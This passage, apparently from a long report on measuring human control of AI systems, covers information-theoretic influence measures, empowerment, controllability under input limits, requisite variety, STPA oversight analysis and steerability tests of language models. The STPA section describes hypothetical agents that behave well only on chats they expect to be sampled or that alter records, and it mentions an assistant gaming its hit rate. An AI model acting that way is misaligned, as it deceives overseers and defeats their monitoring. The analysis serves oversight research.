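|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2 bits | 100% |
| Relabelled | 2 bits | 0% at first, 100% once the overseer has learned the labels |
| Shifting, shift hidden | 0 bits | 25% |
| Shifting, shift visible | 2 bits | 100% |
| Stop-only | 0.81 bits | 50% |
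| Deaf | 0 bits | 25% |

The relabelled agent is the clearest case of influence without control. Mutual information does not depend on what the commands and behaviours are called, or on which behaviour the overseer wanted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this in general for the information between a person's goal and what then happens. In its smallest example, a person has two possible goals, and a working interface achieves the one she pursues 90% of the time. Swapping the interface's two connections leaves the information at 0.9 bits but reduces her success to zero. The paper discloses that the language model Claude carried out the derivations, but this one is easy to check by hand. The paper also credits Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing in 2022 that shuffling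 the keys of an assistive interface leaves the information between key presses and results unchanged.

### Telling a hidden shift from a deaf agent

The shifting agent and the deaf agent work very differently, but an overseer who sees only commands and behaviours cannot tell them apart. Under every command, both agents produce each behaviour a quarter of the time, no matter how many trials there are. This is because, as Touchette and Lloyd explain, any noisy device is mathematically equivalent to a noiseless one that a hidden random variable selects afresh on each run. One could even describe the deaf agent as having a shift, by counting after each run how many places its behaviour lay from the command.

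The shifting agent fixes its shift before the command arrives, so a different command would have changed its behaviour, whereas the deaf agent would have done the same thing regardless.

Now suppose that, before the overseer sends her command, an engineer shows her the random number each agent has drawn. In the shifting agent, the number is the shift. If it is 1 and she wants the agent to stop, she sends "delete". In the deaf agent, the number determines what the agent will do, regardless of her command. She may learn that it is about to draft a reply, but she can't change that. In terms of the formula, once Z is known, the shifting agent's behaviour still has 2 bits of uncertainty, all of which the command removes. The deaf agent's behaviour has no uncertainty left, so the command's influence is 0 bits.

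The overseer of the deaf agent could still produce a record in which every command appears to succeed, by asking for whatever she can see it is about to do. To prevent this, a tester has to decide what she wants before she looks at the number.

It also matters when the number becomes available. If the shifting agent logs its shifts but nobody reads the log until the evening, an investigator can then establish that the day's commands influenced every run, even though the overseer had no control over any of them.

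Janzing and colleagues discuss a version of the shifting agent with two commands and two behaviours. A fair coin decides whether the system obeys the command or does the opposite. Each behaviour therefore occurs half the time whichever command is given, so the average causal effect, a common measure of causal strength, is zero. Yet once the coin has landed, the command determines which behaviour occurs. Janzing and colleagues regard this as a reason to reject the measure.

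Control can be just as hard to detect when it works perfectly. Suppose the overseer can see the shift and always wants the agent to stop. She sends "stop" when the shift is 0, "delete" when it is 1 and so on, and the agent stops every time. Because its behaviour never varies, that behaviour has zero entropy and so zero mutual information with her commands, even for someone who knows the shifts. A colleague reading the logs would see different commands followed by the same behaviour and might conclude that the agent ignores commands.

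The formula fails here because her commands are no longer independent of Z. Janzing and colleagues' full definition, with the cut wire, still works. Random commands would spread the agent's behaviour over all four possibilities, so the link has a strength of 2 bits. (Their own example uses two commands and comes to 1 bit.) Records of a skilled overseer at work can therefore greatly understate her influence. To measure it, a tester has to interrupt her work with randomly chosen commands.

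### Dimmers, switches and rare commands

Philosophers of biology have a related idea called *causal specificity*. A dimmer gives finer control over a lamp than a switch does, because it has many positions and each produces a different brightness. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* quotes James Woodward's 2010 definition, under which a cause is specific if it has many states, most of them each lead to only one state of the effect, few of them lead to the same one, and together they cover most of the effect's possible states. This is close to Touchette and Lloyd's perfect control, except that specificity comes in degrees.

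Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, quantified specificity as the mutual information between cause and effect when someone sets the cause from outside. A dimmer with 16 equally likely positions scores 4 bits and a switch scores 1. A dimmer with the wrong brightness printed beside every position also scores 4 bits, because specificity measures how fine the influence is, regardless of its direction.

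The score also depends on how often the cause takes each value, and Griffiths and colleagues say that specificity is not well defined until somebody chooses these probabilities. Weber recounts one of their examples, a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM. Cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copy of this gene in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. If all of these ways are equally likely, the cutting mechanism scores 15.2 bits. The gene's DNA scores 0 bits because it does not vary among the brain cells studied, even though changing it would change the protein.

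Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that winning the lottery has a large effect on what a person spends each month, but so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is close to zero.

Emergency commands are rare, and mutual information depends on how often each command is sent. In the example, the overseer told the stop-only agent to stop a quarter of the time, and the mutual information was 0.81 bits. If she sends "stop" once in a thousand commands and the other three equally often, it falls to 0.011 bits. If she sends "stop" half the time, it rises to 1 bit. The agent is the same in all three cases and always obeys "stop".

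Whoever measures influence therefore has to decide which commands count. Janzing and colleagues prefer to use the frequencies with which inputs actually occur, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. This suits a scientist who wants to explain what normally happens, but it suits oversight badly, because a command that an overseer hardly ever uses may be the one she most needs to work. Weber argues for a middle course between counting only the values a cause actually takes and counting all the values it could conceivably take. He counts those that could arise naturally with non-negligible probability and without disrupting the rest of the organism. For an overseer, the equivalent would be the commands she might realistically need, including emergency commands, whether or not she has ever sent them.

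### Empowerment

Another way to deal with the choice of probabilities is to use whichever ones make the mutual information largest. The result is called *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has, in words that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. In their original version, the agent carries out a sequence of actions A and then makes an observation O, and its empowerment is

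E = max I(A;O),

where the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the possible sequences.

*Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) emphasises that empowerment counts only potential influence. An agent has it whether or not it ever acts, just as a boiler is controllable in July when nobody is using it. The measure also solves the problem of the rare stop command. The overseer's empowerment over the stop-only agent is 1 bit however rarely she sends "stop", because the other three commands have the same effect and she can only choose between stopping the agent and not stopping it.

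A hidden variable still makes a difference. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over the states of the world first, from a version calculated separately for each state. An overseer's empowerment over the shifting agent is 2 bits given any particular shift, but her general empowerment is 0 bits, and only the general figure applies if she can't see the shift.

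Several researchers have proposed that AI systems should preserve or increase the empowerment of the people they work with. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that a combination of three empowerment rules, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high, could replace Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In 2020, Du and colleagues added an approximation of the user's empowerment to an assistant's reward. This approach is attractive because the assistant does not have to guess what the user wants. As long as she has many options, she can presumably choose the ones she likes.

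Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where this fails. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives her a board of seven switches that affect none of them. At each step she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the board and lets her reach whichever goal she pursues. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. The gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

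The case is artificial, but real computers also offer many useless options. A user who can rearrange every icon on the screen but cannot cancel a payment has a lot of the wrong kind of empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise empowerment for leaving out whether people attain their goals, how limited their reasoning is, and how to combine the interests of several people. (Heitzig also co-wrote the paper with the switches.) Their alternative, like that of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), starts from a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. For each goal, they estimate the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it. They raise each probability to a power greater than 1, add up the results and take the logarithm.

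The exponent makes reliable success count for more. The stop-only agent has a hit rate of 50%, the same as an agent that carries out each of the four commands half the time. With an exponent of 2, the stop-only agent scores 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 1.33 and the other agent scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The overseer has more power over the stop-only agent on this measure because it always carries out one of her commands.

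### What a hit rate adds

Mutual information, causal specificity and empowerment all stay the same if someone scrambles which command produces which result, so none of them depends on the direction of the influence. Janzing and colleagues' causal strength doesn't either. People still use these measures to gauge control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), for instance, equates the highest controllability with the highest mutual information between the control and the state it is supposed to affect. This does little harm for an engineer who knows her machine and can see its state, because she can turn almost any influence into control, but it is misleading for an overseer who lacks that knowledge.

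*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) uses the word "control" even more loosely. It defines a robot as being "in control" of an object whenever the robot's choice of action has any influence on what happens to the object next. A robot arm within reach of a block is in control of it even while moving away, because another movement would have pushed the block. This definition is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to help a robot learn faster by directing its attention to the moments when its actions matter, and the method did so in tests. But by this definition, the overseer of the relabelled agent is in control of it even when every command she sends goes wrong.

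The hit rate supplies the missing direction, because it compares what happened with what the overseer wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a relation between the two kinds of measure. If each goal is equally likely, *p* is the hit rate and *q* is the rate at which she would succeed by chance, then the information between her goals and what happens is at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

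With four commands, *q* is 25%. A hit rate of 100% guarantees 2 bits of influence, 50% guarantees 0.21 bits, and 25% guarantees none. A high hit rate in such a test therefore proves influence, but influence can be large at any hit rate, even zero.

A hit rate of 0% guarantees at least 0.42 bits, because a system can miss every time only if it responds to the commands in some way. The deaf agent would get 20 commands in a row wrong about once in 300 such series. An overseer whose agent has just missed 20 in a row therefore has good evidence that it responds to her, and should look for a relabelling before giving up on it.

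An operator can use mutual information to judge whether she is likely to get what she wants by learning how an agent responds to her commands. Suppose she names each of four actions equally often. One agent has had its labels swapped, so each command reliably produces an action other than the one she names, and no two commands produce the same action. Another agent avoids whatever she names and picks at random from the other three. Both have a hit rate of 0%. The mutual information between command and action is 2 bits for the relabelled agent, so she can get everything she wants once she has learned the labels. For the contrary agent it is only 0.42 bits, and even if she deliberately names something else, the agent will do what she wants only a third of the time. This assumes that neither agent changes its responses when she changes her commands.

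An overseer can also have a high hit rate with no influence. If she wants the agent to sort nine times out of ten, and it always sorts, regardless of what she says, her hit rate is 90% and the mutual information is 0 bits. A tester can rule this out by asking for every behaviour equally often, or by checking what the agent does when nobody gives it a command.

It is harder to say how often the two kinds of measure disagree in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, and ranked the situations by empowerment and by how reliably a well-informed person could attain her goals. The rankings agreed on roughly four out of five pairs of situations. The conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had scrambled the connections. Empowerment is therefore a reasonable first guess at control when there is no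 reason to expect useless options or scrambled connections, but it is a poor basis for choosing the best of several designs.

A single average hit rate can hide differences between commands, and it can change with how often the overseer gives each one. The stop-only agent scores 33% if she hardly ever says "stop", 50% if she says it a quarter of the time and 67% if she says it half the time. Separate figures for each command (100% for "stop" and 33% for the others) do not change with her habits, and they show what she can rely on. These figures still describe only single commands to a system in its present state. What a series of commands could achieve depends on the system's reachable set.

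An operator can estimate hit rates from ordinary logs, as long as somebody records what each user was trying to do and whether it happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise using such figures only to monitor a system and never to train it, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. For instance, an assistant trained to raise its hit rate might learn to steer users towards requests that are easy to fulfil.

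## When does a system pass out of reach although it still responds?

An overseer usually needs a series of commands to bring a system to the state she wants, and the system keeps changing while she sends them. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines, has methods for working out which states such a series can reach. These methods also show how a system can keep responding to every command even after no series of commands can bring it back.

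Engineers start from the system's *state*, a set of numbers that is enough to predict what the system will do, given its future inputs. An *input* is a variable that the overseer sets, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The *reachable set* contains every state the overseer can bring the system to from its current state, with the means and time available. A driver on an open plain can reach any point on it. If her steering locks, she can still accelerate, brake and reverse, but the points she can reach shrink to a line.

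### Kalman's test

Suppose an AI agent keeps a company's customer records, some of which contain errors. The amount of error, x₁, grows by 10% a week because the agent copies old mistakes into new entries. The agent's carelessness, x₂, is measured relative to its normal standard. Each week the overseer can send an instruction, u, which makes the agent more careful if u is negative and less careful if u is positive. Half of the remaining effect wears off each week. The figures are invented and the units arbitrary.

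x₁(t+1) = 1.1·x₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) + u(t)

In this version all the errors come from copying, so the agent's carelessness has no effect on them. The overseer can make the agent as careful as she likes, but the errors will still double about every seven weeks.

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman devised a test that detects this problem from the equations alone. An instruction of size 1 changes the two variables by (0, 1) after one week, and (0, 0.5) of that change remains a week later. The overseer can combine fresh and week-old instructions in any proportion, but both act only on x₂, so no combination will move x₁. If neither pair were a multiple of the other, she could reach any state by combining instructions.

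To test whether a linear system with n variables is controllable in Kalman's sense, an engineer follows the effect of an input for n steps and counts the independent directions in which it can move the state. This count is called the *rank*. If the matrix A takes the state one step forward and B is the immediate effect of the input, the directions to check are B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. The system is controllable if and only if the rank equals n. Here the rank is 1 and n is 2, so the system is not controllable.

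Failing the test is not always serious. If the overseer could act on the errors directly but had no influence on the agent's carelessness, the rank would again be 1, but the carelessness would fade by itself and she could hold the errors down. Engineers call a system *stabilisable* if every part that the overseer cannot reach dies away by itself. The records system is not stabilisable, because the part that grows is out of her reach. Stabilisability is often the better test for oversight, because an overseer needs to stop the dangerous parts from growing but seldom needs to bring a system into every possible state.

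### A line the overseer cannot see

Now suppose that a more careful agent also corrects a few of the old mistakes. The first equation gains a weak link:

x₁(t+1) = 1.1·x₁(t) + 0.01·x₂(t)

The effect of an instruction is still (0, 1) after one week but (0.01, 0.5) after two. These pairs point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the system passes Kalman's test. If x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 0, an instruction of −12.1 followed by one of +6.05 brings both variables to zero in two weeks.

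Kalman's test puts no limit on the size of the input, and real overseers have limits. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1, because an agent can only be told to be so careful before it stops getting any work done. To see what the overseer can still achieve, combine the two variables into one:

z = x₁ + x₂/60

Next week's z is 1.1·x₁ + 0.01·x₂ + (0.5·x₂ + u)/60. The terms in x₂ add up to 1.1·x₂/60, so the whole expression simplifies to

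z(t+1) = 1.1·z(t) + u(t)/60.

Each week z grows by a tenth of itself, and the strongest instruction reduces it by 1/60. The overseer can reduce z overall only if z/10 is less than 1/60, so z must be below 1/6, or about 0.167. When the agent is at its normal standard, x₂ is 0 and z equals x₁, so she can bring the errors back down only while x₁ is below 1/6.

If x₁ starts at 0.1 and she does nothing, it reaches 0.161 in week 5 and 0.177 in week 6. It crosses the line sometime between those two weeks, but the records look no different when it does. The table gives x₁ thirty weeks after each of these dates if she sends the same instruction every week.

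| She starts in | Most careful (u = −1) | No instruction (u = 0) | Most hasty (u = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 5, x₁ = 0.161 | 0.10 | 2.81 | 5.52 |
| Week 6, x₁ = 0.177 | 0.38 | 3.09 | 5.80 |

The strongest instructions make a difference of 5.42 in both rows because, in a linear system, an input changes the outcome by the same amount whatever state the system is in. Given the same amount of noise, a measure of influence such as empowerment would therefore be equal for both rows. But the errors in the first row are shrinking to zero, while those in the second are still growing and will keep growing whatever she does. After week 6, every instruction still changes x₁, but none reverses its growth.

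She can still slow the growth of the errors. From week 6, they would take 19 weeks to reach a level of 1 if she did nothing and 46 weeks if she pushed as hard as she could. Someone with stronger means might step in during the extra 27 weeks. An overseer who could send instructions twice as strong could bring the errors back from anywhere below 1/3, so her manager may still be able to correct them after she no longer can.

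### What more means can buy

Doubling the means doubles the highest level of error from which recovery is possible. But the errors double about every seven weeks, so each doubling of the means allows only about seven more weeks of delay. Slowing the growth of errors helps more. If they grew by 20% a week, the limit for recovery would be 1/14, or 0.071, and the system that starts at 0.1 would be beyond recovery from the first day.

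Powers an overseer has but will not use don't count either. If she never sends an instruction stronger than half the permitted maximum, the line falls to 1/12, or 0.083, again below the starting point. She would lose control of errors she could have cleared up in a few months with stronger instructions.

Engineers have long worked with such limits. An actuator, the part that carries out a command, such as a motor or a valve, is limited in how hard it can push and how fast it can change. In *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, Glattfelder and Schaufelberger studied systems that diverge exponentially and have both actuator limits. They found that a standard remedy for overloaded actuators could not enlarge the "very limited" region from which such a system returns to its target, and proposed a different design that could. A better strategy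 can therefore bring a system back from states where a poor one would fail, but no strategy can move the line at 1/6, because the derivation already allows the overseer to give the strongest instruction every week.

The overseer's own commands can also take the system across the line. She can move x₁ from 0.1 to 0.5 by telling the agent to hurry, or just by waiting, but she can't move it back. An overseer who asks only whether she can reach a state may therefore miss that she can't return from it. *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) puts a filter between the operator's commands and the controller, because a design that works for small commands may fail when commands are large enough to push the actuators to their limits.

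### Delay and misleading readings

Delay lengthens the overseer's job well before it makes the job impossible. If she sends the most careful instruction every week from the beginning, z reaches zero in 10 weeks. She can then stop, because from that point both variables halve every week by themselves. If she starts in week 5, the same job takes 36 weeks, and if she starts in week 6, z never reaches zero.

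The error level alone is a poor guide to which side of the line the system is on. After she starts in week 5, x₁ keeps rising for five more weeks, to 0.190, because her instructions act on the agent's carelessness first and on the errors only later. Her efforts are working by then, although they appear to be failing because the errors are well above 0.167. The agent is now so careful that z is only 0.158. If she gets discouraged and skips a single week, z rises to 0.173 and the system is out of her reach.

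Someone who checks only the records can just as easily make the opposite mistake and be reassured by a system that is out of reach. Suppose that during a busy period she tells the agent to hurry as much as it can, starting when x₁ is 0.1. After three weeks x₁ is 0.159, still below 0.167, but the agent has become so careless that z is 0.188 and the errors are already out of reach.

When information arrives late, she has to act at a lower level of error. If three weeks pass between an error appearing and her first response to it, the error grows by a third (1.1³ = 1.331). With the agent at its normal standard, she must respond to any reading above 0.125, although an up-to-date reading of that size would be no cause for alarm.

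For faster systems, the margin may be too short for a person to react. Stein (2003) warns in *Respect the unstable* that inadequate control of inherently unstable systems has led to deaths. Most of the dangerous applications he has in mind run away too quickly for anyone to control by hand, so people can use them only because automatic controls react fast enough. Barrett and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with AI systems that act faster than their overseers. An overseer who can't react in time has to act on predictions, and her predictions of a complex AI system may be poor. She could leave the reacting to another automatic system, as aircraft designers do, but then she would have to oversee that system too.

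### Enough different responses

The overseer loses control of the records agent because her one instruction is too weak. An overseer can also fail because she has too few kinds of response, however strong each one is. Ross Ashby analysed this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). *Ashby Ch 11*, an online rewrite of his chapter on requisite variety, presents it as a two-player game on a table of letters. One player chooses a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other sees the row and chooses a column, which stands for a response. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

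| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the second player wants outcome *a*, she answers disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. With different answers, she could get *b* or *c* every time. A player who can cancel every disturbance can therefore bring about any outcome she likes, which is why Ashby thought perfect regulation and perfect control go together.

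Without response γ, she can still get *a* after disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 now leads to *b* or *c*. With α alone, each disturbance produces a different outcome and she cannot change any of them. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* generalises this. If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The mail agent that shifted its commands can be described by the same kind of table, with four rows and four columns, and the overseer needed all four commands to be sure of getting what she wanted.

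She also needed to see the shift. In Ashby's game the second player sees the row before choosing, and if she didn't, her three responses would be no better than one. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for control but not sufficient.

An off switch violates the condition about repeated outcomes, since its column has the same entry, "off", in every row. This one response can therefore deal with any number of disturbances, as long as "off" is an acceptable outcome. An overseer who needs the system to keep running must have as many responses as there are kinds of trouble that call for different treatment. Ten faults that may each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and if the right treatment depends on the combination, a manual with one entry per fault will not be enough.

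AI can add disturbances, as with the fake evidence that swamps the courts, and it can also reduce the number of responses people have. Chin and colleagues point out that this reduction happens when people lose skills they no longer practise, or when a firm dismisses staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. A response is also lost when nobody in the organisation considers it acceptable, which has the same effect as deleting its column from Ashby's table.

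### Finding the fault in the loop

An overseer whose system has gone wrong often can't tell whether she lacks strength, speed, responses or information. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Barrett and colleagues borrowed from safety engineering, can help her find out. It is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, in which accidents can happen even when every component works as intended.

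An analyst using STPA first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. She then draws the control structure, which shows who directs what, by which commands and on what information. Next she looks for ways the overseer's commands could be unsafe. The overseer may fail to give a needed command, give an unneeded one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one up for too long or too short a period. Finally, she works out how each of these could happen.

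Barrett and colleagues analyse a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read terrorism suspects' group chats and flag any plan for a bombing. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified plan. Human overseers read samples of the flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with intelligence from other sources. They can add or remove search terms, change the agent's instructions, retrain it or take it out of service. Unsafe commands might include leaving a failing agent in service, updating one that was working, acting too late, or returning an agent to service before it is fit.

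Suppose the agency learns that its agent failed to flag a real plot. The fault may lie in *observation*. If the overseers read two in every hundred unflagged chats (an invented figure), there is a 98% chance they missed the chat with the plot, even if the agent hid nothing. They would probably notice a fault that affects thousands of chats but overlook one that affects a few.

The overseers may also have seen the evidence but made the wrong *decision*. In Barrett and colleagues' analysis, they might miscalculate the agent's error rate, or rely on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its mistakes. Their picture of the agent, which STPA calls the *process model*, may also be out of date, for example because the suspects have adopted a new code. Reading more chats would not help if they draw the wrong conclusions from the ones they have.

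The decision may be right but the *command* too slow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the suspects change their code every ten days, and testing and approving an update takes fourteen. Each update teaches the agent a code that the suspects have already abandoned. Every command changes what the agent flags, but none makes it flag the current plot. The agency could fix this by approving updates faster, without improving the agent.

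The most troublesome fault is in the *feedback*, the information overseers use to judge what their last command achieved. In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample and follows its instructions only in those. The samples look better after each correction, so the overseers believe that the correction worked. They could hide from the agent which chats they will sample, but in another scenario the agent alters the chat records. The overseers would then have to rely on the outside intelligence, which does not pass through the agent.

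STPA also identifies a case in which obedience is the problem. The agent finds patterns that indicate a bomb plot better than the overseers' search terms do, and starts using those patterns instead. The overseers notice that it is ignoring their terms and force it to comply. This restores their control over the flags and raises their hit rate, as measured by whether the agent did as it was told, but it also makes a plot more likely to get through.

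Barrett and colleagues report Leveson's view that control systems often decay for a long time before anything goes wrong. People grow complacent when there are no accidents, and their understanding of the system becomes outdated as it changes. Eventually some event exposes several weaknesses at once, and the investigation concentrates on that event. Leveson recommends looking for what allowed the weaknesses to build up, and catching them earlier through regular audits and by checking the system whenever someone changes it. The errors in the customer records followed a similar course. By the time anyone had a reason to complain about them, the week in which the outcome was decided might have been long past.

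Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, but this is weak evidence that it works, since they applied their own table of causes to a case they had devised. They did not compare it with other methods and do not claim that it finds every hazard. The detailed analysis covers a single loop with a human overseer and a system already in operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents, malicious people inside the organisation and the regulators above it. STPA also involves no measurement, so the agency can use it to identify that updates may arrive too late, but not to determine whether a fortnight is too long.

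### Where the analogy with machines breaks down

Calculating a line like the one at 1/6 requires equations with defined state variables. For a computer-based agent, the state would have to include the model's parameters, the text it is working from, the files it has written and the permissions it holds. Although that list is complete in principle, it is useless in practice because nobody knows which few of these billions of quantities matter. In the inbox incident, the one that mattered was whether a summary included a single sentence. Hardly anyone would have thought to monitor that beforehand, and it changed all at once rather than growing by 10% a week.

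Institutions are no easier to measure. A ministry's willingness to carry out an unwelcome order is harder to record than its budget or staff numbers, and officials may disagree about whether that willingness has changed. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applying the law to institutions and whole nations "more art than science". That seems fair, because a manager can use the law to ask whether her staff have enough ways to respond, but she can't count the disturbances and divide by the number of responses.

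The other difficulty is that the system may respond to being steered. The errors in the customer records grew at the same rate whether or not the overseer was trying to reduce them, but an AI agent that can predict her checks may behave differently because of them, and a department threatened with reform may find allies in parliament. Each attempt at control can then change the equations she used to plan it. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues quote, compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies" that are "prone to sudden phase-shifts". If that is right, a smooth past record is little help in finding the line. A society might cross it while its people still had plenty of influence on events, and nobody would be able to say when it happened.

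Barrett and colleagues reasonably argue the other side, pointing out that analysts have already applied STPA to organisations, which are full of people who conceal things, have their own aims and know that someone is watching. In their example, a chief executive uses layers of management to direct a company of thousands whose combined abilities far exceed hers. They concede that AI systems may differ from employees in speed, in how hard they pursue an objective and in how widely they can deceive. A further difference is that a chief executive can usually count on some employees to report the others, while it is unclear how far an overseer could rely on that among many copies of the same model. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether the framework extends to AI systems much more capable than people. They add that if an analyst cannot draw a working control structure for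 a proposed system, that failure shows nobody should build it.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a heavy wheel turned through a spring and an electrical circuit that, with suitably matched parts, responds to every input exactly as the wheel does. An engineer can therefore study the circuit instead of the wheel, but Ashby warns that such a correspondence "may hold only over a certain range". If someone stretches the spring too far, it stays stretched, and the circuit would not show this change. The two-variable example has the same weakness when used as a model of an AI system. It shows that influence can outlast controllability, but the figure of 1/6 applies only to that example. For a real AI model, researchers have to estimate the reachable set from outside by trying many inputs and recording where each one leads.

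## How is the steerability of AI models tested, and what have the tests found?

*Steerability* is how well an AI model's behaviour can be controlled, as measured in tests. A tester chooses target behaviours, gives the model a command for each one and compares what it does with the target. She also runs the model on the same inputs without any command, because a model that always writes formal prose will appear to obey a request for formal prose. She then measures behaviour that the command was not meant to change, because a command can produce the target behaviour but make other behaviour worse.

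### Overshooting and drifting

A hit rate shows how often a model misses its target, but not how it misses. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts. They scored each text before and after, from 0 to 1, on reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. The *steering error* is the distance between the scores the user wanted and those of the rewrite.

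They split this error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is how far the model overshot or fell short in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. *Orthogonality* measures side effects as the distance the text moved in directions nobody asked for, divided by the total distance it moved.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 and the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.7. The difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. Both scores rose by 0.2, a total distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. The user didn't ask for the 0.2 change in formality, so the orthogonality is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

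Real models did about as badly as the hypothetical one. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest, and therefore best, median orthogonality of the models compared, at 0.718, but its typical rewrite still changed other qualities of the text about as much as it made the requested change. Larger models were better at judging how much to change but hardly better at avoiding changes nobody had requested. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455, while orthogonality fell only slightly.

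Much of the drift matched a pattern in ordinary prose, where difficult texts tend to be formal. When users asked only for a harder text, the models also made it more formal. Llama-3.3-70B's steering error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. This drift would rarely show up in a test made up of common requests, so Chang and colleagues sampled their targets evenly.

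Telling the model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. Having the 8-billion-parameter model write four versions and keeping the best one helped more. This reduced its error to 0.404, below the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 achieved in one attempt. The small model could therefore write better texts but seldom did so on its own.

Training a model to reduce its steering error on two of the scales cut the mean error from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's score on side effects was misleadingly good because it copied out the source text in 13% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects. When the researchers rewarded only the absence of side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025 but miscalibration rose to 1.46, meaning that the average miss was larger than the change the user had requested.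 Tests therefore need to measure success as well as side effects. The models in this study are well behind today's, so its figures are probably out of date, but the distinction between missing the target and causing side effects still applies.

### Mapping what a model can reach

A tester can ask which targets a model can reach at all, instead of measuring the distance to each one. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for any model that accepts prompts, without looking inside it. It treats a conversation as a control process, in which the user's messages are the inputs and a score for a quality such as formality is the output.

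The tester starts a conversation with an opening unrelated to the task. She draws a command at random, such as a request for a story that is 37% formal, lets the conversation run for a few turns and records the score. After many repetitions from the same opening, every score within 0.1 of one she recorded counts as reachable from that opening. She then does the same with other openings. The scores reachable from every opening form the estimated *controllable set*.

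The number of conversations she needs follows from a short calculation. Divide the formality scale into ten bins and ignore any bin that random commands hit less than 5% of the time. A bin at exactly 5% escapes one conversation with a probability of 0.95 and 104 conversations with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁴ = 0.0048. With ten bins, the chance of missing at least one is no more than ten times that, or 4.8%. So 104 conversations are enough for 95% confidence. In general, with *N* bins, a threshold *p* and an accepted risk of error δ, she needs at least

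log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

conversations, and never fewer than *N*. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the model works. In a check on one model, about 40 conversations would have been enough, so the formula is cautious but not wildly so.

A second formula gives the number of openings. With the paper's settings, the two formulas require about 60 openings and 200 conversations from each. The tester can then be 95% confident that almost every outcome in the estimated set can be reached from at least nine in ten openings.

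The guarantee is weaker in the other direction. The estimate seems able to omit outcomes that belong in the set, although Cheng and colleagues write that it never does. An outcome reachable from 95% of openings ought to count, but a single failure among the 60 removes it, so it would survive only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). Full coverage is therefore an impressive result, but a few awkward openings may be enough to cause poor coverage.

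Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models on several simple tasks. The table shows how much of the desired range each model could reliably reach, with five worked examples in the first prompt and up to five turns of conversation.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a story | Not all | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
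| An odd or an even number, as requested | Not all | 100% | Not all |

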